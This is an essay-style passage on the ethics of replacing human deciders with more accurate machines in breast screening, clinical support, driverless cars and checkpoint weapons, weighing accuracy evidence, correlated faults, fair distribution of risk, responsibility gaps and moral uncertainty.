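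Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%. People using the AI reached 69%, less than if they had always accepted its answer. When the same researchers asked people to identify birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people managed 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the machine. If so, a human override is least useful when the AI is more accurate, which is when a duty to use the more accurate decider would require using the AI.

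Newer AI hasn't changed this. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 420 more recent papers on generative AI. People again did better with AI than without it, by about half a standard deviation. Where researchers also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. Teams did better when the human and the AI did different parts of a task, but these comparisons between studies don't prove that dividing the work caused the difference.

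The same thing happened in a trial with 50 doctors that Sánchez reviews. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, those who couldn't scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the program's most urgent warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 20% of these warnings, and the experts considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases, so giving clinicians good advice evidently isn't enough if they remain free to ignore it.

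But following the machine can also lead to errors. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real program would get wrong, so the results show how easily people can be misled, not how often it happens.

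*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports a British study that replaced the second of two human readers with Google's program, using old scans from about 45,600 women. Pairs of specialists then reviewed the disputed cases, and at one of the two centres they also reviewed cases that both readers had flagged. The human reader or the program had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers before this review, but only 8.8% remained flagged afterwards. The specialists had overruled the program on 93 women who had cancer or would develop it.

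The specialists' review raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%, sparing about 3,900 women a needless recall. It also cleared about 117 women with cancer whom the first reader or the program had flagged, so it avoided about 33 needless recalls for each cancer missed. Overriding the flags was therefore justified only if missing a cancer is less than about 33 times as bad as a needless recall. The specialists had some excuse for their misses. Of 84 overruled cancers whose position was known, the program had marked the wrong place in 36, so a doctor who looked there would have seen no tumour.

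Human readers may be more likely to correct a machine's mistake than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a mistaken first opinion came from AI rather than from another human reader. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the setting the researchers had chosen.

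Using the machine may also reduce the skill of the people it is compared with. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Before their hospitals introduced AI, they found growths in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, the machine's lead over unaided doctors could grow without the machine getting better, and the doctors' decisions to override it would become less useful.

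### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the best evidence about machines that can kill strangers who never agreed to use them. In 2025, researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, in four cities, with the number expected from human drivers on similar roads. Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury. The company's later figures, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, were similar.

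This is much better evidence than any simulation, because the cars met real pedestrians, cyclists and drunk drivers. But it comes from the company that makes the cars, and it covers only the places where the company chose to operate. It is also weaker on deaths than on injuries. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would typically have one or two over 127 million miles. They would have about a one in five chance of having none, so a record of no deaths over that distance would be encouraging but could still be luck.

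If weapons decisions caused 10 wrongful deaths per 1,000, a few thousand decisions would be enough to show a large improvement, but nobody could ethically let an untested weapon make them.

### Weapons

No public study appears to have compared autonomous weapons with soldiers facing the same decisions in the field. Neither Arkin's simulations nor the 2006 survey of American troops makes this comparison. So the premise that a machine would make fewer fatal mistakes at the checkpoint is still a prediction.

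The American analyst Larry Lewis has used military records from Afghanistan and elsewhere to study how soldiers come to harm civilians. Often the weapon hits what the soldiers aimed at, but they have mistaken a civilian for a fighter or failed to notice civilians nearby. In 2013 Lewis reported that during one year of the war in Afghanistan, drone strikes were about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. Humans controlled those drones, so the finding isn't evidence about autonomy, but it does show that cameras and precise missiles don't guarantee greater safety for civilians.

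Before the American strike in Kabul in August 2021, drone crews and analysts followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and mistook the water containers that men loaded into it for explosives. The missile hit the car and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. More accurate aim would not have saved them, because the missile hit its intended target. A machine that recognised water containers might have saved them, but one programmed to look for a white Toyota with a bomb in it might have made the same mistake faster. Lewis argues that human control should cover the whole process leading up to an attack, not just the final decision to fire.

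An army could collect much better evidence without letting a machine shoot. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's program in working clinics, where it read new scans but had no influence on anyone's care. A checkpoint machine could record when it would have fired while soldiers made the real decisions. If the soldiers let a car through and it drove home, the army would know that firing would have been a mistake. If they shot, investigators could look for a bomb. An army that claimed a duty to use the machine without running such a trial would be guessing that the machine was more accurate. The trial wouldn't show how attackers would adapt once they knew a machine was making the decisions, for instance by disguising a car bomb as something the machine ignores.

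### What a better average leaves out

Whether there is a duty to use the machine depends on how its accuracy compares with that of whoever would otherwise decide. In a Kenyan clinic, that person is usually a clinician with a three-year diploma and no senior doctor to consult, so a program that is worse than a specialist could still be the more accurate decider. In Sweden, two radiologists would otherwise decide. At the checkpoint, it might be an operator watching through the machine's own cameras from somewhere safe, and a machine that is more accurate than a frightened soldier might not be more accurate than that operator.

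Researchers also have to weigh mistakes by how serious they are. For every 1,000 women, Google's program flagged about 1.8 more women with cancer than the first reader did, but also about 9 more healthy women. Google's program is the more accurate decider if a missed cancer is more than about five times as bad as a needless recall, which most people would accept. The case for greater accuracy is weaker in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system in African primary healthcare* (2026), in which doctors reviewed 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics. The language model had fully removed a risk from the clinician's notes in 118 cases, but 67 of its harmful recommendations had ended up in the final notes. If those recommendations were typically twice as dangerous as the risks it removed, it did more harm than good.

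A program can have a good overall score and still miss the patients who are dying. In one set of hospital data, 13.2% of patients died, so a program that predicted everybody would live would be right 86.8% of the time. Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested for this weakness in programs that predict deaths in intensive care (*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, 2025). They created artificial patients with dangerously abnormal readings, such as a very high or rapidly worsening heart rate or blood pressure, and the programs missed 66% of these cases. The programs were fairly simple statistical models, not language models, and doctors estimated the risk for only some of the artificial cases. The result is still a good reason to test any program on the emergencies that matter most, since ordinary test data contain few of them.

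A machine may also perform differently in a new place. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's program at 12 London sites without acting on its results, it flagged 11% to 12% of women, compared with 4% to 5% for the first human reader. They had set its threshold using scans from 2016, and by 2023 the clinics' patients and equipment had changed. The program could still tell cancers from healthy scans about as well as before, so the researchers raised the threshold. It then flagged 6.7% of women at one of the two screening services and 10% at the other, still more than the 4.7% that the first human reader flagged at both. Had the program been making real decisions, many healthy women would have received frightening letters.

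A hospital cannot rely on the average across published studies. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, gives an average score of 0.89 for programs working alone. The score is the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen scan with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a new clinic, the score could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96, and a program at the bottom of that range might be worse than the doctors it replaced.

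The same caution applies to groups within a population. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disadvantage for any ethnic group, but their study included only 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity. If cancer was as common among them as among the rest, about 20 had it. The program caught nearly 5% fewer of these cancers than the first reader, a difference of one woman, which is too small to show whether the program is worse for this group. Even very large studies can leave this question open. Berz cites the risk of hidden harm to minorities as one reason a better average alone should not create a legal duty.

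A program can harm a group because of what it was trained to predict. Sánchez describes an American program that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost. It predicted costs accurately, but because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it rated the Black patients as less in need. By one estimate, predicting illness instead would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. A weapon trained on soldiers' past decisions to shoot, instead of on who had been carrying a bomb, could repeat the soldiers' prejudices in the same way and be scored as accurate for doing so.

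### One fault in every machine

A thousand copies of one program can all start making the same new mistake on the same morning, which rarely happens with a thousand soldiers. Suppose that in 100,000 checkpoint decisions a year, soldiers would wrongly kill 1,000 people and machines would wrongly kill 600. Over ten years, the machines would save 4,000 lives.

Now suppose that once in those ten years, a faulty software update makes every machine mistake a common type of roof rack for a gun mount. The machines then wrongly kill 200 people per 1,000 decisions instead of 6, which is about 53 extra deaths a day. If the army takes 75 days to find the fault, roughly 4,000 more people die, which cancels the benefit of the whole decade. If it switches the machines off after two days, about 106 more people die, and the machines are still far safer than soldiers overall.

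A one-year trial would have a nine in ten chance of missing the bad year, in which case it would measure 6 deaths per 1,000 decisions. That average can be correct for the trial year and still leave out the bad year, which determines whether the machine is more accurate overall. The duty to use the machine depends as much on how quickly people would notice a fault as on how often faults occur.

At a checkpoint, they would probably notice soon, because dozens of families would be dead with no bombs found. They might not if the machines attacked from a distance and the army recorded all the dead as enemies. In medicine, people did overlook a widespread failure. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that when independent researchers finally checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of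 the cases, and about 88% of its alarms were false. Each doctor saw one patient at a time and couldn't see the overall pattern.

Human deciders can fail together too, for example when headquarters wrongly orders every checkpoint to treat white cars as hostile. Once engineers find a machine's fault, they can correct it in every copy at once. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because their software could drive them into chains and gates. The remedy was a software update, which took much less time than retraining 1,200 drivers would have.

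An army can also limit the damage by installing each update on a few machines first. If only 5% of the checkpoints had received the faulty update, it would have caused fewer than 3 extra deaths a day while the army watched for problems. Keeping some soldiers trained to take over would make it easier to switch the machines off. These precautions cost money and delay useful updates, but without them the figure of 6 deaths per 1,000 applies only to years when nothing goes badly wrong.

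### When a human should still weigh private evidence

Even a well-tested machine may lack information that its user has. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) argues that people should defer to a reliable machine by default, but that its answer should not simply replace their own reasons. Lange would have them hold back when the question lies outside the area where the machine has been tested, when the machine shows signs of bias or of repeating the same error, when a comparably reliable person or machine gives a different answer, or when the user has evidence that the machine plausibly didn't take into account.

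The last of these, which covers Meehl's broken leg, is the most useful and the easiest to abuse. Suppose that after a program clears a mammogram, the chance of cancer is 1 in 500. The woman then mentions a lump. Among women the program has cleared, lumps like hers are 30 times as common in those with cancer as in those without. Her odds of cancer rise from 1:499 to 30:499, a chance of almost 6%. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless test, testing is justified above about 5%, so the doctor should investigate. If the lump were of a kind only 5 times as common in women with cancer, the chance would be about 1% and the program's answer should stand.

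A faint shadow on the scan is different, because the program has already analysed the scan. If it accounts properly for such shadows, its estimate of 1 in 500 already includes this one, and a doctor who raises the estimate because of the shadow counts the same evidence twice. Lange's word "plausible" could let a determined doctor raise the estimate anyway, since nobody can be sure what an opaque program took into account. It would be safer to ask only whether the program received the information.

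Information that the machine lacks can still mislead people. In the British study of disputed scans, specialists overruled the machine on 93 women who had cancer, and three-quarters of these women had earlier scans on file. In about two-thirds of those cases, the specialists said that the earlier scans had changed their decision. Perhaps a suspicious spot looked harmless because it had barely changed in three years. The earlier scans may also have helped the specialists clear many healthy women, so this finding is not a reason to ignore them. But such overrides need the kind of test that Dawes wanted for any exception to a rule.

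Lange also hopes that asking experts to look for reasons not to defer will keep them skilled. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt this. Its doctors still did every examination themselves when they used AI, yet their unaided performance seems to have declined. People who are supposed to catch a machine's mistakes probably need regular practice without it.

The same distinction applies at the checkpoint. If an officer knows that a wedding party will drive past at speed with people leaning out of the windows, the officer should stop the machine from firing, because it never received that information. An officer who is watching the same camera feed as the machine and merely feels that a car looks wrong has much less reason to fire when the machine would not.

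## Fair risk, moral uncertainty and blame

Suppose a good trial confirmed the checkpoint figures of 6 wrongful deaths per 1,000 decisions for the machine and 10 for soldiers. Some drivers could still object to the switch, because their own risk may not fall even if the total does. Simpson and Müller take this complaint seriously even though they defend autonomous weapons. They start from just war theory, under which an army can't justify wronging one person merely by pointing to benefits for others.

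### When fewer deaths are not enough

Simpson and Müller set two conditions for using such weapons. The weapon must expose the other side's non-combatants to less risk of wrongful death than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as is technically feasible. The first condition stops an army from protecting its own soldiers by putting civilians at greater risk. Robots that saved 50 of its soldiers but killed 5 more civilians would fail this condition.

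To show why totals aren't enough, Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman's *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008). Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die unless someone intervenes. Lenman compares policies E and F, and Simpson and Müller add G and H.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
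| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

Policy F saves nine more people than E, but it raises the risk of death for a million people. About 2 of them would die with no policy, and about 10 would die under F. Each of them could say that the government had made them less safe in order to make others safer. On Lenman's view, whoever imposes a risk must aim their precautions at the safety of each person affected, and must be able to justify the result to each of them.

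Nobody has this complaint about policy G, which removes the danger for half the population and halves it for the rest. Policy H is fairer still, because it spreads the same 10 deaths evenly, and Simpson and Müller would require it if it were available. It isn't available with robots, because they remove the danger to the army's own soldiers while foreign civilians still face some. But refusing G because it is unequal would leave everyone in more danger than necessary. A strict rule of equal risk would have forbidden Oskar Schindler to rescue some Jews from the Holocaust because he couldn't rescue them all.

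Civilians might also object that they never agreed to the new danger robots pose. Simpson and Müller answer with the example of a valley that often floods. If the council builds a dam, the villagers face the new risk that it will burst, but they are still better off if they are less likely to drown.

The first condition compares the risk to civilians as a group, so a machine can meet it and still treat some of them as policy F does. If one driver in ten is a farmer and the machine often mistakes tools for weapons, it might wrongly kill 24 in every 1,000 farmers and 4 in every 1,000 other drivers. The average is 6 in every 1,000, but the farmers were safer with soldiers. To satisfy Lenman, the machine would have to reduce the risk for every group that the army can identify in advance. The army could leave decisions about farm vehicles to soldiers and the rest to the machine, which would lower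 the average to 4.6.

Applied without limit, this rule would let a tiny increase in a few people's risk block a large benefit to everyone else. It would be absurd to reject a policy that saved 20 of the 40 people because it raised one village's risk from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 499,000. Fairness to each group is a strong reason, but a large enough benefit to others can outweigh it.

The second condition is harder to apply. Read literally, it might forbid the checkpoint machine because engineers could reduce its 6 wrongful deaths to 4 with another year's work. If the army kept its soldiers there for that year and they made 100,000 decisions, the delay would lead to 400 more wrongful deaths. It makes more sense for the army to use the machine now and answer for any avoidable delay in improving it. The condition also supports Wood's objection to lethal machines. An army can't justify a lethal robot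 just by comparing it with soldiers if a nonlethal robot could block the road instead.

American officials made a similar comparison when the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. These weapons scatter small bombs, and those that fail to explode can kill people who find them later. According to the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, officials said that at most 2.5% would fail, compared with 30% to 40% of Russia's, although earlier Pentagon reports had given a rate of 14% or more for some American ones. Out of 1,000 small bombs, a 2.5% rate would leave 25 duds and a 14% rate would leave 140. Even if the 2.5% figure is right, failing less often than Russia's weapon doesn't show that 25 duds are acceptable, or that no other weapon would have left fewer.

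### Patients for whom the better tool is worse

In the earlier skin-cancer example, a program misses 6 cancers per 1,000 patients and doctors miss 10, but among the 100 patients with dark skin, the program misses 3 and doctors miss 1. If the hospital uses the program for everyone, those 100 patients are in the same position as the million people under policy F. If it uses the program for the other 900 and keeps doctors for these 100, the total falls to 4 and no group is worse off than when doctors diagnosed everyone.

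Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, defend this kind of arrangement. They would temporarily leave out patients who are under-represented in a program's training data if including them would harm them. They warn that waiting until the program works equally well for everybody would foreseeably cause many unnecessary deaths among the patients it already serves well. In the skin-cancer example, waiting means 6 more missed cancers per 1,000 patients, and patients with dark skin gain nothing in the meantime.

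Selective use does create an inequality. When doctors decide alone, they miss a cancer in about 1% of patients in each group. With selective use, that figure falls to a third of 1% for one group and stays at 1% for the other. If the second group has had worse medical care for generations, its members have reason to be angry, even though nobody's care has become worse. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, argues that people who stand to lose from a risky activity can demand protective standards and a share of the benefits. The patients left out could similarly demand, for example, that the hospital spend some of its savings on collecting images of dark skin, so that something like policy H becomes available.

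Some attempts at equal treatment would hurt the people they are meant to help. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a treatment that benefits patients who escape its side effects and harms the others by the same amount. If doctors had to treat equal shares of two groups, they might have to treat minority patients whom the treatment would probably harm and turn away majority patients whom it would probably help, leaving both groups worse off. The paper's alternative is a "maximin" rule, under which decision-makers choose whatever is best for the worst-off group. In the skin-cancer example, patients with dark skin do equally well whether the hospital waits or uses the program selectively, so selective use is better because the other patients gain from it.

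A hospital can apply these tests only if it knows how each group is doing. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes a score for each group that adds what the tool contributes to the share of the group who would stay healthy without it. The overall score is a weighted average of the groups' scores, so a gain for a large group can hide a loss for a small one. When groups are very small, as in the British breast-screening study, even separate results may not show which groups have lost.

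### Who answers for the machine's mistakes

However fairly an army distributes the risk, the machine will wrongly kill 6 people, and their relatives will want to know who is responsible. Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that nobody might be responsible. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding them would take too much effort. If a human had done this, a court could try them for a war crime.

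The programmers built a machine that learns from experience, so they couldn't predict or control this decision, and they may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people. The commander sent the machine into battle but didn't choose the target. The machine did, but Sparrow thinks only something that can suffer can be punished. If a machine could suffer as a person does, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using machines to spare soldiers. Sparrow holds that in a just war it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death, because otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

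Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape adults' control but too immature to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison, that if an army sends out a machine that isn't fit to choose targets, those who sent it are to blame. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, had children abducted and armed, and he is clearly responsible for the killings they committed. Someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets them drive off alone is likewise responsible for what happens.

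That reply works when someone has been negligent. It doesn't cover cases where engineers built a machine properly, regulators tested it and commanders used it as intended, but it still killed an innocent driver. Here, Simpson and Müller rely on the tolerance level. If a bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If it collapses in the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because making the bridge stronger would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

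With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether they meet the required level of safety. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than 1 patient in 1,000, regulators have to count cases across many patients to tell whether it exceeds that limit. Likewise, if the checkpoint machine is allowed 8 wrongful deaths per 1,000 decisions, the army can find out only from many decisions whether the rate is 6 or 9. If it is 9 because the engineers did poor work, they are to blame. Regulators are to blame if they never set or enforced a limit, and commanders are to blame if they used a machine designed for open country in a crowded market.

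If the machine meets a properly chosen level, Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for the deaths that remain. This concedes something to Sparrow, but he asks for someone to take responsibility, which people can do without being at fault. In Simpson and Müller's example, a drug company knowingly sells a drug that will harm a few patients. Even if selling it is right, the company is responsible for the harm and may owe those patients compensation. Similarly, the army could tell the dead driver's family who approved the machine, what level they set and why. The law could go further and make the manufacturer pay for every wrongful death, which would give the manufacturer a reason to keep reducing those deaths.

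Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. A victim's family would then know who was responsible, but a careful general wouldn't be guilty of an accident just because they had agreed to take responsibility for it. Requiring the general to resign or pay when things went wrong would be more useful, because it would give them a reason to examine the machine before agreeing.

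### Who answers for keeping soldiers in charge

Sparrow asks only about deaths the machine causes. If keeping soldiers at the checkpoint leads to 4 more wrongful deaths per 1,000 decisions, someone may have to answer for those deaths too.

*The Soldier's Share* describes a case in which leaders were to blame for leaving a human in place. Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq, joined others in raping and murdering a 14-year-old girl, and he also killed her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had waived its rules to enlist him despite his criminal record. At a mental health screening before the murders, he said four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but his superiors kept him on duty. Schieman blames them as well as Green, and uses the case to argue that commanders are responsible for the soldiers and machines they send into battle.

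Green's leaders ignored clear warnings about him, whereas an army that keeps ordinary soldiers at a checkpoint is relying on competent people, even if they make 10 honest mistakes per 1,000 decisions. But Simpson and Müller's second condition rests on armies' duty to take reasonable precautions for civilians, and that duty can't apply only to armies that use robots. If the army has a well-tested machine that would make 6 mistakes per 1,000 decisions, and can use it without creating a worse danger, it fails to take a reasonable precaution by keeping the soldiers.

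The distinction between doing harm and allowing it is no defence at the checkpoint, because the army shoots the drivers with or without the machine. A minister might still feel less responsible for deaths that result from leaving things as they are. But if Parliament both sent the army to war and banned the machine, it can't say that it merely let the drivers die, even though it shot nobody itself.

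A neutral country that votes for an international ban is further from the killing, but it isn't quite a bystander. It is trying to stop others from using something that may protect civilians, which is more like holding back a lifeguard than failing to rescue a swimmer. The vote could still be right. Simpson and Müller admit, for instance, that autonomous weapons might make it too easy to start wars, and a ban that prevented a war could save far more people than the weapons would.

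The distinction has more force in medicine, but "we only let them die" is a poor excuse there too, given what hospitals owe their patients. The distinction may also mislead hospitals about their record. Suppose doctors would miss 10 cancers and a program would miss 6, including 2 that the doctors would have found. If the hospital switches to the program, those 2 patients can complain that it missed cancers the doctors would have found. If the hospital keeps the doctors, 6 patients could complain that the program would have found their cancers, but they may never learn this, so a hospital that worries only about complaints would keep the doctors.

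The soldier who shoots an innocent driver by mistake isn't to blame for the army's choice of decider, because she didn't make it. An officer who has a tested, authorised machine and leaves it switched off because he dislikes it is to blame. If the army never tested or bought one, the officials who make those decisions are responsible. If the law forbids the machine, the officer and the officials have a good excuse, and the lawmakers must justify the ban. More than one group can be to blame. If officials hid the results of a trial and lawmakers never asked for them, the guilt of one group doesn't reduce the guilt of the other.

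Unless the machine was recording what it would have done, nobody knows which of the 10 dead drivers it would have spared. But the complaint remains, because the army exposed every driver, including those who got home safely, to an extra risk of 4 in 1,000 by keeping its soldiers.

### How much ignorance excuses

All of this assumes that the people in charge knew, or should have known, that the machine was safer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, one starting point is that people are to blame only if they knew what they were doing and knew its moral significance, unless their ignorance was itself their fault. Goodrich (2023), in *In Defense of Moderation*, gives the example of Anne, a lifeguard who left a training session early to smoke, knowing that she might miss something important. She therefore never learned how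 to resuscitate infants, and a baby died whom she could have saved with that training.

How much people have to find out depends on what they are going to do. *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (Guerrero 2007) gives the example of Jack and Jill, who both want to know whether an old house is empty. Jack is counting the town's residents, so he can knock, put his head round the door and shout. Jill is about to demolish the house, so she has to check every room. In another of Guerrero's examples, a president consults every relevant expert and thinks hard before signing a law, and she isn't to blame when it does more harm than good for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

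A defence minister deciding whether to use the machine is in Jill's position. A minister who never asked for tests has little excuse, because 400 lives are at stake at 100,000 checkpoint decisions a year. One who buys the machine on the manufacturer's word has no better excuse, because it might turn out to kill 14. A minister who runs a proper trial and waits for the results isn't to blame for the deaths in the meantime, even if the machine proves better. But waiting may also cause avoidable deaths, and after a while the need for more evidence stops being an excuse.

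Moral mistakes are harder to excuse than factual ones. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, compares Hannah, who takes her spouse to a good restaurant that happens to serve bad food, with Hannibal, a father in the 1950s who saves for his son's college education but not for his daughter's. Both meant well, and Hannibal's views were common at the time. Yet Hannibal should feel guilty when he realises his mistake, whereas Hannah need only be sorry. By the same reasoning, a minister would be excused for being misled by a trial, but not for wrongly thinking that having a human decide was worth 400 lives a year. But people disagree about whether that view is wrong.

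### Caution when the morality is unclear

Guerrero argues that people can be to blame for taking a moral risk even if they have thought carefully and remain honestly unsure. In his example, Douglas wants to eat a pig, though he has plenty of other food. After a reasonable effort, he still doesn't know whether pigs matter enough morally for killing one to be wrong. Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame if he kills the pig anyway. He holds that someone who knows they don't know whether a living thing has significant moral status shouldn't kill it unless they believe something of substantial moral importance compels them to.

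Guerrero's principle does not imply that armies shouldn't let machines kill while it is unclear whether this is wrong. Nobody doubts the moral status of the people at the checkpoint, so the principle would have to cover doubts about how someone dies as well as about who does. More importantly, Guerrero makes an exception for substantial moral reasons, and preventing 4 wrongful deaths is surely one. If Douglas had to choose between killing the pig and letting a child die, caution would not require him to spare the pig. *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012) similarly argues that killing animals for food is reckless because it risks a serious wrong with no comparable moral benefit.

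Jill's duty to search the house is closer to the soldiers' situation. The soldiers don't know whether the driver is an attacker, which suggests they should check more carefully before killing. If the machine checks better, that counts in its favour.

Weatherson doubts that uncertainty about morality should make people cautious at all. In one example, Carla is baking a cake for other people and thinks there is a small chance that the bottle in her hand contains arsenic, so she must not use it. In another, Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and is nearly certain, correctly in this example, that it is permissible. Weatherson thinks she may eat her steak. Carla's caution comes from concern for the people who will eat the cake, but Martha has concluded that the cow's interests don't forbid the meal, so she could refuse it only out of concern for being moral, whatever that turns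 out to involve. Following the philosopher Michael Smith, Weatherson calls this a fetish, because he thinks a good person rescues a drowning child for the child's sake and not in order to do the right thing.

The philosopher Dan Moller defends caution with the example of a medical school dean choosing a research plan. Four of the ten members of his ethics committee consider the plan a moral catastrophe, but he chooses it because it involves slightly less paperwork. This does seem reckless. Weatherson replies that the dean should find out why they object. If they know that the plan would hurt patients, he should listen. If they merely prefer a different moral theory and he already knows all the facts, their disagreement gives him no reason to change his mind. The last claim goes too far, because people who have studied a question for years may have noticed something he has missed. But Weatherson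 is right that the dean should ask exactly what they think is wrong.

Weatherson's objection is also weaker against caution about autonomous weapons than it first appears. A minister who hesitates because machine killing may be disrespectful is thinking about the people who would die. Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might exploit others, since these are particular faults rather than wrongness in general. Disrespect seems to be a fault of the same kind. For this reason, he no longer claims to have a general answer to Guerrero. He adds that such a possible fault can be a weak reason, easily outweighed by others, so we must still ask how much weight it should have.

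### How bad machine killing would have to be

This calculation treats all 1,000 decisions as killings, although at a real checkpoint most would end with a car driving on. Of these killings, 10 are wrongful if soldiers carry them out and 6 if machines do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that killing by machine is wrong in itself, even when the target has lost the right not to be killed. If it is, all 1,000 machine killings involve this wrong.

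Let *w* be how bad each such wrong is, compared with one wrongful death. The expected badness of these wrongs is 0.2 × 1,000 × *w*, or 200*w*. The machine prevents 4 wrongful deaths, so the two options are equally good when 200*w* = 4, or *w* = 0.02. Human control has the lower expected badness if each wrong would be more than a fiftieth as bad as a wrongful death.

That threshold is low, but it rises if the machine would wrong fewer people. If only 100 of the 1,000 decisions ended in a killing, *w* would have to exceed 0.2. If enemy fighters had no claim to a human decision and only the 6 innocent people did, *w* would have to exceed 3.3. In general, *w* must exceed 4 divided by the product of the number of people wronged and the chance that the view is right.

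| Chance that machine killing is wrong in itself | 1,000 people wronged | 100 people wronged | 6 people wronged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.8 | 13.3 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 0.008 | 0.08 | 1.3 |

The last column shows that the innocent driver's claim alone is weak support for human control. The wrong of being killed by a machine would have to be greater than the wrong of the killing itself, and much greater unless the view is very likely to be right. The argument is much stronger if the machine also wrongs the fighters whom it lawfully kills, as Sparrow's argument from respect implies.

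The 20% chance is a guess. Much of the evidence for the view is that people find the idea of a robot hunting them horrifying. Simpson and Müller expect this horror to fade with familiarity, as people's reluctance to use self-service checkouts did. If so, it may be weak evidence about morality. But people can also get used to things that are wrong. Guerrero discusses an ancient slaveholder whose society took slavery for granted, and that acceptance was no evidence that slavery was permissible.

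Setting *w* is harder still, because a view that counts deaths and a view about respect have no common unit. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord examine choosing the option with the highest expected "choiceworthiness", meaning the strength of each moral view's reasons for it, weighted by the chance that the view is right. That requires comparing the strength of reasons across views, and *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) argues that such comparisons are meaningless.

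One could instead ask people who think the wrong is real what they would trade for it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser conceded that saving 9,000 civilians might outweigh their objection. If the machines killed 50,000 fighters in the same war, anyone who accepted that trade would be setting *w* at about 0.18 or less. This upper limit is still nine times the break-even figure, so even such a large concession doesn't settle the checkpoint case.

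Some people hold that no number of lives can justify machine killing. On their view, *w* is infinite, so the calculation favors human control even if the chance that they are right is one in a million. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, because the most extreme view determines the result however unlikely it is. Someone else could hold just as firmly that an army must never kill innocent people whom it could have spared, and the calculation would then have an infinite loss on each side.

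There is also more than one way to hedge. The philosopher Ted Lockhart recommends choosing whatever is most likely to be right. With an 80% chance that machine killing isn't wrong in itself, that means choosing the machine, while maximising expected value means choosing soldiers whenever *w* is above 0.02. Weatherson points out that a person who is unsure which rule to follow would need a further rule to choose between them, and could be unsure about that one too. *Rationality and Moral Risk*, a doctoral dissertation, gives hedging only a "moderate" defence. That seems about right, because a moral doubt can count for something even without an exact number.

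Caution doesn't automatically favour human control either. As Weatherson notes, Martha can always eat vegetables, but a legislator who bans meat risks wrongly restricting people's freedom. A minister who must send either soldiers or machines has no morally safe option. Civilians may have the right that Cantrell describes to the safer weapon. If there is a 50% chance that they do, and violating it makes each avoidable death 50% worse, the 4 extra deaths count as 5 and the break-even figure rises to 0.025. The moral risk to soldiers that worries Riesen would raise it further.

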